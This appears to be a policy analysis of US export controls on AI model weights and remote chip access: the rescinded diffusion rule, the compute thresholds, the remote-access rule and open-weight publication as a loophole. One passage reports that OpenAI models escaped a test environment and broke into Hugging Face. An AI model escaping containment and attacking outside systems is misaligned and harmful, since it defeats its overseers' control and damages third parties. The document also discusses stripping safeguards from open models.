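BIS abandoned the weight control two days before companies had to comply with it, and its stated reasons had little to do with weights. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In November 2026 BIS deleted it and, in the same document, restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

### The announcement of May 2025

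On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule but gave no date for either.

BIS said it dropped the rule mainly because the rule would have held back American innovation by imposing new requirements on companies, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. According to Morrison Foerster, the announcement came amid protests from industry and US partners and allies.

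Neither reason was specifically about weights. Most of the protesters probably cared more about the limits on chip sales, which would have immediately cost Nvidia and the cloud companies business. The complaint about a second tier could have applied to weights too, because a Swiss or Israeli company faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not make that argument. Four months earlier, BIS had determined that its expanded controls were necessary for national security. In May it did not explain why that was wrong for weights or claim that a weight control could not work, so its decision is poor evidence about whether weight controls are necessary or workable.

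On the same day, BIS issued guidance about training models for Chinese customers. It warned that an exporter might need a licence to send advanced chips to a cloud provider if the exporter knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered providers that already had the chips and changed how they used them, and Americans who supported such training.

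BIS was applying existing end-use rules, which did not cover an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company or the later transfer of its weights. But BIS used a similar design in November 2026, when it again put the licence requirement on the chips and made it depend on the data centre's customers, this time without a military condition.

### Eighteen months on the books

Although BIS declined to enforce ECCN 4E091, the entry stayed on the control list, and the regulations still required a licence for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. In principle, BIS could have begun to enforce that requirement.

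For chips, this arrangement caused confusion. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send the most powerful chips to Chinese companies' operations abroad. The AI diffusion rule merged that requirement into a new worldwide one. When BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the old one still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the old requirement still applied and that non-enforcement covered only chips for other companies. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said the guidance closed an opening that the Commerce Department had created in May 2025, and that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. BIS maintained that there had been no opening, but it let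 data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

The weight control caused no such puzzle, because it was new in January 2025 and BIS had no older version to fall back on. A Chinese developer that sent a model covered by 4E091 back to China during those eighteen months would have broken the rule as written, but BIS had said it would take no action. The entry was still on the list in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

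Meanwhile, Congress was working on controls for rented compute. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reported that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026. Li concluded that US export controls were no longer limited by geography, but this was premature because only one chamber had passed the bill. When BIS acted in November, it relied on an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

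### What BIS deleted and what it kept

BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, by the investment writer Michael Gayed (2026), BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights in § 734.9(l), the licence requirement in § 742.6, red flag 28 and the definition of "model weights". It also removed the licence exception for companies from the 18 partner countries and the validated end-user system for data centres.

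Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the part of the AI diffusion rule that applies the foreign direct product rule for chips worldwide. A Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip in Malaysia is therefore still subject to the EAR, but a model trained on it is not, unless some other provision applies.

Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but they no longer have their own entry on the control list. A developer would therefore normally need a licence only if the recipient or end use were restricted, or the destination were under embargo.

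The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason specific to weights in its press release, which doesn't mention them, or in its summary of the rule. The summary, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the deletions as formalising what BIS had announced in May 2025.

There are two plausible explanations, though both are guesses. One is that the weight control depended too heavily on the rest of the rule to survive alone. Its review policy, its main exception and its warning to cloud providers all relied on the list of partner countries, and the administration objected to sorting countries in this way. To keep the weight control, BIS would have had to rewrite most of it. The other is that BIS expected to need the control less, because if Chinese companies cannot rent enough chips to train an advanced model abroad, they have no such weights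 to bring home.

Gayed offers a third explanation. He argues that policing "mathematical weights" on servers around the world was central planning, and that it drove allied governments towards suppliers outside the United States. The objection deserves an answer, but he gives no example of a government that changed supplier because of the weight control, and the chip quotas are a more likely cause.

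### Controlling the rental through the chips

The new § 744.24 requires a licence for the export, reexport or in-country transfer of advanced chips if the person making the transaction knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. When a Chinese company logs in to a server in Malaysia, that still does not count as an export.

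BIS had a legal reason to control remote access through the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS reaffirmed in 2014 its 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. Wiley's lawyers think the new rule narrows that position considerably without quite overturning it. BIS has always had authority over the chips, and it now requires a licence for them based on who the data centre's customers are. BIS calls this a logical extension of the requirement that already applied when a Chinese company bought chips for its own data centre abroad.

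The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, because the control depends on where the customer is headquartered. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead places the affected data centres in countries under arms embargoes. The control doesn't seem to cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that an American company buys and uses at home is never exported. A Chinese company renting from a US data centre would then need no licence under § 744.24.

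"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. In the hard-drive case, the data centre would have had to find out who owned or controlled the developer's Malaysian entity. If the 300 servers held eight H100s each, the rental would have been about three times the threshold.

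A provider also can't stay under the threshold just by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, but it would struggle to use them for a single training run.

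How to count a provider's customers is less obvious. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries and in another to "an entity" headquartered there. A data centre with 20 small Chinese customers could be over the threshold under the first wording but might have no single customer large enough to exceed it under the second.

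Under the rule, US-origin chips also keep that status when they are inside foreign-made servers. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters cannot use the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with little US content when they know that the data centre will supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

BIS will review applications case by case. The weight control had a presumption of denial for Chinese companies, so the new policy is milder on paper, though much depends on how BIS uses its discretion. It could approve a rental on condition that the customer trains no model above a certain size, or leaves the weights where they are. Without such a condition, the regulations no longer stop the customer from sending the weights home after training.

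Unlike the 2025 rule, the new control doesn't distinguish between training a model and running it, because BIS wants to deny Chinese companies enough computing power for either. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in online shops or choose posts on social media, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations. It also creates some work for data centres, because the same chips can train a recommender or a language model, and IaaS providers don't normally look at what their customers run.

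### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought its chips in 2024 for a local bank, and in 2027 it rents them to a lab in Beijing instead. Although the chips have not moved, the change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, and the new rule requires a licence for it if the rental is above the threshold. The owner or operator has to apply, even if it had no part in the original export.

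The new rule applies to the rental itself, regardless of when the provider bought its chips. This differs substantially from the AI diffusion rule, under which a provider with older chips could train a large model for a Chinese lab as long as it properly addressed the warning about weights.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to a data centre that was already renting to the lab before 19 November 2026. If it carries on, nobody has exported anything and the end use has not changed. BIS has given such data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off their next order of chips than a penalty for breaking the law. That threat may be enough to persuade a company that needs new chips every year or two to comply.

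BIS went further and made claims about the legal status of data centres that had served Chinese companies before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion will presumably cite it if BIS tries to punish them.

### Licences for five countries

The rule's second main part applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

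Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files regular reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly, and Gayed says the first cycle began on 1 December. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Gayed, writing for investors, welcomes this as an advantage for American companies. The exemption does not extend to § 744.24, so either company needs a licence if it wants chips to serve a large Chinese customer.

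BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could respond by restricting imports, requiring more licences or lowering the country's status in the export control system. It could also put companies on the Entity List, so that they would need licences for many more US goods. In 2025 the administration had criticised the AI diffusion rule for harming relations with second-tier countries. The new rule singles out far fewer of them, but those countries have some reason to feel that they are still treated as second-tier.

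### The first reactions

The rule's authorship drew immediate attention. In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS, which will have to run the licensing system, did not explain the arrangement in the press release.

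The Commerce Department was under political pressure to act. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned the week before the release, after disclosures about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips.

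The lawyers' criticisms are mostly about how the rule will work. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider submitting comments on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, but it is accepting them until 19 January 2027 and can amend the rule afterwards. The 90-day period for existing services ends four weeks later, so data centres with Chinese customers may have to apply for a licence, or give up those customers, before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

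## Which models would a weight control cover?

The remote access rule only requires BIS to count the chips in a data centre, but a weight control would also require it to decide which models are advanced enough to need a licence. ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless an exclusion applied. "Parameters" here means the weights, so the entry did not cover the model's code or training data.

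The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little. It also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. The threshold was the same for every kind of model. One of the dangers BIS cited was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that helps non-experts make weapons. Specialised scientific models have generally needed far less than 10^26 operations to train, so the control would not have covered most of them.

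### Counting the operations

BIS counted the operations in pre-training (the long first stage) and in all later training, such as fine-tuning. In its worked example, passing one piece of data forward through a simple network with N weights takes 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

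The count covers the operations that the training requires, so neither the choice of hardware nor the time chips spend idle affects it. Unlike TPP, it isn't adjusted for numerical precision. An H100 can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who trains in 8 bits could reach the threshold in roughly half the time.

Operations used to collect and curate training data did not count towards a model's total. This could have left out much of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers to a problem and is trained on the ones that score well. But BIS added a technical note saying that if more than 10 per cent of the operations went into training on unpublished data from a single model, the operations used to generate that data also counted. Earlier versions of a model counted as the same model, so the note seems to cover a model that learns from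 its own answers. At or below 10 per cent, the developer could leave out the operations used to generate the data.

### Models built on published ones

The entry did not cover published weights. If a company trained a published model further and kept the result private, BIS exempted that model too, unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever was higher.

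Other accounts give different numbers. BIS's own preamble gives 2 × 10^25 operations. WilmerHale gives 10^25 operations and 10 per cent, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeats those figures. The control list entry, which is the operative text, has the higher figures.

The meaning of the 25 per cent is less clear. The entry refers to the operations "defined in Note 2", but it has two notes with that number. One defines a training operation, which suggests that the 25 per cent is a share of the model's own training. The other deals with the most advanced published model, and *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, treats the 25 per cent as a share of the operations used to train that model.

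This made no difference in January 2025, because a quarter of the reference figure exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations only if the figure exceeds 10^26, and BIS knew of no published model trained with that many. It could matter a lot later. If the best published model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations to train, ArentFox Schiff's reading would let a company add 10^26 operations to a much smaller published model without needing a licence for the result.

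Even the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 operations is generous, since 8,000 H100s would take about three months to reach it at the efficiency assumed earlier. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemption covers virtually all models derived from published ones, because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training. That is probably right for ordinary fine-tuning, though a large reinforcement learning programme could exceed the limit.

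### The moving floor

BIS also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one. It reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download. As published models improved, the exclusion would apply to more closed models, which *The Open Weight Paradox* calls a ratchet effect.

To apply the exclusion, someone would first identify the most advanced published model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. They would then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any model trained with fewer operations was outside the entry. BIS specified that this threshold should not fall as methods improved, so that a model exempt one year would not need a licence the next.

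The preamble describes this as an exemption for closed models that are "less powerful" than the best published model. The entry, however, compares the closed model's training compute with an estimate of the compute needed to match the published model's abilities, rather than comparing the two models' abilities directly. If the estimate is 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 is exempt even if secret techniques have made it far better than the published one, while a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 needs a licence even if its training went badly and it is worse than the published one.

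Better published models raise the floor only if they also need more compute. If a developer publishes an excellent model that took 8 × 10^25 operations, the estimate cannot be much above that figure, which is below the 10^26 at which the entry starts. A weaker closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would still need a licence, although by BIS's reasoning nobody would have any incentive to divert it.

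### Who did the classifying

An exporter could apply most of the definition by adding up its own training operations, but the moving-floor exclusion required an estimate that a company could not easily make alone. BIS let exporters classify their own models under this exclusion if they relied on its published guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, they could ask BIS.

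Under § 748.3 of the regulations, anyone could already ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an item's correct classification number. An American lab unsure about a model would have had good reason to ask, but a Beijing lab that had trained a model in Malaysia would have had much less, since it would be disclosing the model to BIS and might well end up needing a licence.

### Altered, merged and distilled models

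Suppose a lab started from a published model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. If it added 2.4 × 10^25, the total would pass 10^26, but the new model would be exempt because the additional training was under the percentage limit. If it added 3 × 10^25, the model would be covered, unless a larger published model had raised that limit. Read literally, the rule also allowed the lab to add 2.4 × 10^25, publish that version and start again with a new allowance. Closed models had no such allowance, so every fine-tuned version of a covered closed model was also covered.

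A quantised copy was still covered, because shrinking the file does not change how much computing the training used. For models trained abroad, the note in AGORA's copy of the rule also covers "other techniques", which presumably include pruning (removing the weights that matter least).

It is harder to tell whether the control covers a merged model. A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing and works best if both descend from the same model. If either one is covered, the merged model is probably covered as a modified version of it. But suppose a closed model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and two teams each trained a copy of it with another 3 × 10^25. Each copy has a total of 9 × 10^25 and is exempt. The merged model draws on 1.2 × 10^26 operations, counting the shared training once. The entry does not mention merging, so the developer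 would have had to ask BIS whether to add the two teams' training together.

BIS dealt with distillation in more detail. Under its technical note on generated data, if more than 10 per cent of a student model's training operations used unpublished outputs from a single closed teacher model, the student's total also included all of the teacher's training operations. A student trained with 10^24 operations could therefore be covered if training its teacher had taken 2 × 10^26. If the teacher's weights were published, only the operations used to generate the data were added.

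A developer could avoid this by publishing the teacher's outputs as a dataset before training on them, or by keeping each teacher's share below 10 per cent. If several closed teachers together supplied more than 10 per cent, BIS added only the training of the largest. The note doesn't make clear whether BIS did this when each teacher's share was below 10 per cent.

The rule on distillation would also have been hard to apply in good faith. A Chinese company that trained a model on Claude's answers would need to know how many operations Anthropic had used to train Claude, and Anthropic does not publish that number. BIS could perhaps get it from Anthropic, but would then need to know how much of the Chinese company's training had used Claude's answers.

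### Training in two places

A developer could also split the training between rented chips abroad and its own chips in China. It might run the first 6 × 10^25 operations in Malaysia, send the half-trained weights to Beijing, and run another 6 × 10^25 there. BIS counted all of a model's training wherever it took place, so the finished model meets the 10^26 threshold. But the weights sent from Malaysia were still below the threshold, so sending them required no licence.

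BIS had partly anticipated split training runs by requiring validated data centres to get permission for even part of a covered model's training. Other providers had only red flag 28 to guide them, and a provider can see the training on its own machines but not what the customer plans to do at home. The customer could truthfully say that its run in Malaysia would stay below 10^26 operations.

A developer that does the first stage of training abroad and the next in China has to move the weights only once, which avoids the difficulty of linking two distant sites. It still needs enough chips in China to finish training, and it usually went abroad because it lacked them. As Chinese companies obtain more chips at home, whether domestic or imported, they can do more of the training there and bring the weights back earlier.

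A developer can often improve a model's performance by having it reason at length before answering, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. BIS counted the computing used to train a model to do this, but not the computing used each time someone runs it. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have been exempt even if, given an hour to work on a problem, it outperformed a covered model that answered at once.

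### Where current models stand

According to WilmerHale, in January 2025 BIS did not believe that any existing model met the definition. The rule makes this explicit only for published models, but it refers to models trained with 10^26 operations as "the next generation". BIS was therefore drafting a control for models it expected to appear soon.

Models trained with more than 10^26 operations have almost certainly appeared. Leading American developers do not usually disclose the training compute of their newest models, so any count of models above that threshold is an estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research that found the training compute of leading models doubling about every six months. If the largest models were just under 10^26 in January 2025 and the trend has continued, the largest models at the end of 2026 are above 10^27. Most of the leading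 closed American models would then be well above the threshold, before any adjustment for the moving floor.

It is less certain whether a control would cover the largest Chinese models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as the first published model in what Moonshot calls the three-trillion class. If K3 used every weight for every token, its training would have reached 10^26 operations after 6 trillion tokens. But most recent models of this size use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through a small part of the network. If K3 uses a tenth of its weights for each token, it would have needed 60 trillion tokens. Anyone can work out the fraction from the published files, but the files don't include the amount of training data.

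As another rough guide, the table shows how long each reported cluster would take to perform 10^26 operations, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 20,000 H200s, which Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used for K3 | Nearly five months |
| 36,000 B200s, which ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia | About five weeks |
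| 320,000 H100s, or the equivalent, which BIS would have allowed one validated company in one country in 2027 | About nine days |

K3 could therefore be on either side of the threshold, and ByteDance's cluster could easily take a model past it. The last row shows limits from the AI diffusion rule itself, which Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials set so that each cluster would be about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. They must have expected leading developers to pass 10^26 easily by 2027, yet the entry had no schedule for raising the threshold. Unless BIS amended it, only the moving floor would keep the threshold up to date.

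K3 may not have raised that floor. If developers could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations using published methods, the floor would still be below the threshold. If they needed 2 × 10^26, every closed model trained with fewer operations would be exempt, including those of other Chinese companies. To settle this, BIS would need to estimate K3's training compute and judge which published methods are the most efficient.

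### Compute or capability

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing a general consensus that, for a fixed architecture, more compute goes with better performance. It added that developers set a compute budget before they start, so a company can know in advance whether it will need a licence. Ansari gives three practical reasons why regulators like compute: large training runs need physical infrastructure that uses a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted.

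The phrase "for a fixed architecture" is the weak point, because architectures change. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as conventional models trained on more than six times as many tokens. For models of the same size, that means roughly a sixth of the training compute. If a similar reduction held at the largest scale, a model whose abilities once took 10^26 operations to train would need fewer than 2 × 10^25, and the entry would not cover it.

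BIS knew that compute was an imperfect measure. It wrote that developers of closed models had secret methods for getting more ability out of the same compute, and that it would consider better measures as they became available. The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. If the government is worried about cyberattacks, a test of hacking ability is more relevant than the amount of compute used in training.

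In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the results of such a test of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. They did so a week after the model's release and four days before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the full weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a JavaScript engine. The best earlier published model had scored 24 per cent. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

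The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would probably have done less.

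A regulator can learn much more about the danger from these results than from an estimate of K3's training compute. The results also suggest that general benchmarks, which BIS planned to use for the moving floor, could be a poor guide to cyber risk. Moonshot claimed that only two models were better than K3 overall, but K3 was far behind the best closed models at hacking.

Turning such scores into a legal threshold would be difficult. If one model succeeds in one of ten attempts and another in six, the first result is statistically compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and the second with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the law required a licence for models that succeed in at least 30 per cent of attempts, ten attempts could not reliably place either model on the correct side of the threshold. More attempts would narrow these ranges, but the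 result would still depend on the tools and instructions the testers gave the model.

A test also has to wait until the model is trained. The developer could in principle have it tested then, because the licence requirement applies when the weights are transferred. But a cloud provider has to decide whether to accept a customer before training, when there is no model to test, so some measure of compute is hard for it to avoid.

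The most serious difficulty is getting access to the models. The British and American testers could assess K3 because Moonshot had released it, but a Chinese company that trains a model for its own use in Malaysia does not have to let anyone test it. If BIS made a test a condition of an exemption, a company that wanted the exemption might cooperate, or it could submit a deliberately weakened copy. A company that intended to ignore the licence requirement would not apply for one.

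Compute partly shares this problem, because a regulator who cannot inspect the developer's logs must rely on the developer's own count of operations. Ansari finds that the compute rules in the EU and the former US reporting requirements relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. He also warns that developers could avoid thresholds through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting a run across several providers.

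For a rented cluster, however, the provider is a second source of evidence, because it knows how many chips the customer used and for how long. Even at their full 8-bit speed, 5,000 H100s could not perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a provider that rented them out for that long could rule out a complete covered run without looking at the customer's data. Ansari rates such monitoring as deployable now, since providers already keep the records for billing. Software has also identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

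The provider's records give an upper limit on the operations in one place, not the model's total. They do not show whether the customer started from a model already mostly trained elsewhere, whether the data came from a closed teacher, or whether the training will continue in China. A regulator could still use them to pick out the largest runs and question the provider. It could then reserve capability tests for models whose developers seek an exemption. According to Ansari, EU law already treats 10^25 operations as grounds for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities. A weight control could use a similar presumption, and the records would give the regulator some evidence if the developer refused to cooperate.

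## Does publishing the weights defeat the control?

A developer can defeat the control by publishing its model's weights. A Chinese lab that trained a model in Malaysia could have put the weights on a public website without a US licence, and anyone in China could then have downloaded them. The 2025 weight control would have restricted only the models that developers wanted to keep private.

### Why published weights were exempt

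Under § 734.7 of the EAR, technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. Published material is generally not subject to the EAR, so nobody needs a licence to send it to China, and its owner doesn't need BIS's permission to publish it. The exemption is partly practical, since a licence can't keep information from one country when everyone else can read it. It also keeps BIS from having to approve scientific papers.

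Some open models come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. This condition restricts who may use the model more than who may redistribute it, so Llama 3.1 would probably still have counted as published.

ECCN 4E091 excluded published models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tied its foreign direct product rule for weights to that entry, so the rule did not cover published models either. BIS also limited where validated data centres could store or send covered weights, but exempted intentional publication.

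BIS said it made the exemption because the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently" outweighed the risks. This was an easy judgement in January 2025, when BIS knew of no published model trained with 10^26 operations. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* offers a more political explanation: the backlash against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that covered open models and that the governor vetoed in 2024.

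The risks have grown since then. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. *The Open Weight Paradox* (Vinicius Gomes, 2026), a paper with the same title as the LessWrong essay, reports the institute's finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

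The benefits of publishing weights have grown too. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main public site for sharing models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the material included real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

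### The way out for a lab that trains abroad

Suppose the weight control were in force and a Beijing lab had trained a covered model near Kuala Lumpur. To send the weights home privately, the lab would need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. But it could instead upload them to a public site, where its colleagues in Beijing could download them like anyone else.

The lab would have to publish the weights before it moved them, because a later release doesn't excuse an earlier transfer. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. If Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand, as some accounts suggest, and used more than 10^26 operations, an enforced weight control would have required a licence to copy the model to China before 27 July. Moonshot could have complied by running K3 in Thailand until then, or by publishing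 the weights on 16 July.

A lab might not even have to publish its best model. As written, the 2025 rule exempted private models built on published ones if the extra training stayed under a generous limit. The Beijing lab could publish an early version of its model, train it further in Malaysia within that limit, and take the improved version home without a licence.

The exemption would also have given a Chinese lab a reason to publish a dangerous model it would otherwise have kept private. A terrorist group could then have downloaded the model and stripped out its safeguards, which was one of the dangers BIS had cited to justify its claim over foreign-made weights.

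### Which Chinese labs publish their best models

Many Chinese labs would give up little by publishing their weights, because they already do so. Hedlin lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. Uren cites a product director at Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM, who said in late 2025 that companies had to be open for people to use their models. Sharma sees a longer-term commercial plan, in which Chinese companies give the weights away, sell products and services around them, and profit from the resulting dependence.

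Outsiders can't see everything that a lab holds back. Moonshot almost certainly published its best model in 2026, since its K3 model came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking that Uren cites. Z.ai probably did the same with GLM-5.2 and GLM 5.3. Lawfare reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence the day after the June order on Anthropic's models.

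The evidence on DeepSeek and Alibaba is less clear. Developers usually give the name "Flash" to a smaller, cheaper member of a family, so the release of V4.1-Flash doesn't show that DeepSeek published its strongest model. In September 2025, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, private while publishing smaller Qwen models. Hedlin's list shows that Alibaba published a version of Qwen3.8, but doesn't show whether it was the best version.

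Of the large developers, ByteDance is the most likely to have withheld the weights of its best models. In 2025 it offered its leading Doubao models only as a service and published the weights of smaller models, and no Doubao model appears on Hedlin's list. If it trained a new Doubao model on its planned cluster in Malaysia, a weight control could make it choose between giving away a valuable product by publishing the weights and applying for a licence.

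Labs that publish weights today may not be able to for much longer. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce was discussing tighter export controls on AI models with the country's large cloud companies. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the talks covered overseas transfers of both weights and training data. Uren expects the Chinese government to grow uncomfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with control, since Xi Jinping used a single July speech both to encourage open source and to call for AI to be secure and controllable.

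A Chinese restriction on publishing weights would make an American weight control more useful, because more of the best models would stay closed and labs could no longer use the exemption. But if Beijing also stopped companies from sending training data abroad, fewer of them would train models there.

### Requiring a licence to publish

BIS could require a licence to publish the most advanced weights, so that developers could not avoid the control by posting them online. Since 2020, § 734.7 has kept certain gun-making files subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, if a 3D printer or machine tool can use them directly. BIS could add a similar exception for large models. It could limit the requirement to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, which would spare American developers.

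Such a rule would matter most to the data centre. A Malaysian provider could no longer disregard licensing because a customer had promised to publish the weights. But a lab willing to defy BIS would need to upload the weights only once, after which BIS could punish the lab, and perhaps the provider, but could not recall the copies.

Just Security objects to export controls on open models more generally. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access, while foreign users could still steal them or get them through intermediaries. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. Just Security instead proposes assessing each model's risks before release, so that a model able to help design bioweapons might go only to vetted researchers. That could work for an American developer under independent oversight, but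 a Chinese lab would have to submit its model voluntarily unless the United States made submission a condition of access to chips.

Gomes thinks restrictions on open models could move the danger elsewhere. If people can't get a model openly, some will turn to unofficial copies or to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Countries that cannot train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. He cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the kind of chips used for AI. This is a good argument against restricting all open models, but a weaker one against a rule for a few very large ones, which most countries that can't train their own models would struggle to run anyway.

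Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in early 2025 to ban exporting AI models, including open ones, to China or importing them from there. The import ban would stop Americans from using Chinese models, but it would not stop a lab in Beijing from downloading weights that it had trained in Malaysia and published.

The US government showed little sign in 2026 of wanting to license publication by its own companies. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open models were exempt from the government's voluntary review of new leading models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The campaign was a response to officials' hints of export controls on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation.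 Tech Policy Press argues that the campaigners went too far, and that the review should include open models even if banning them would be a mistake.

### Controls that work despite publication

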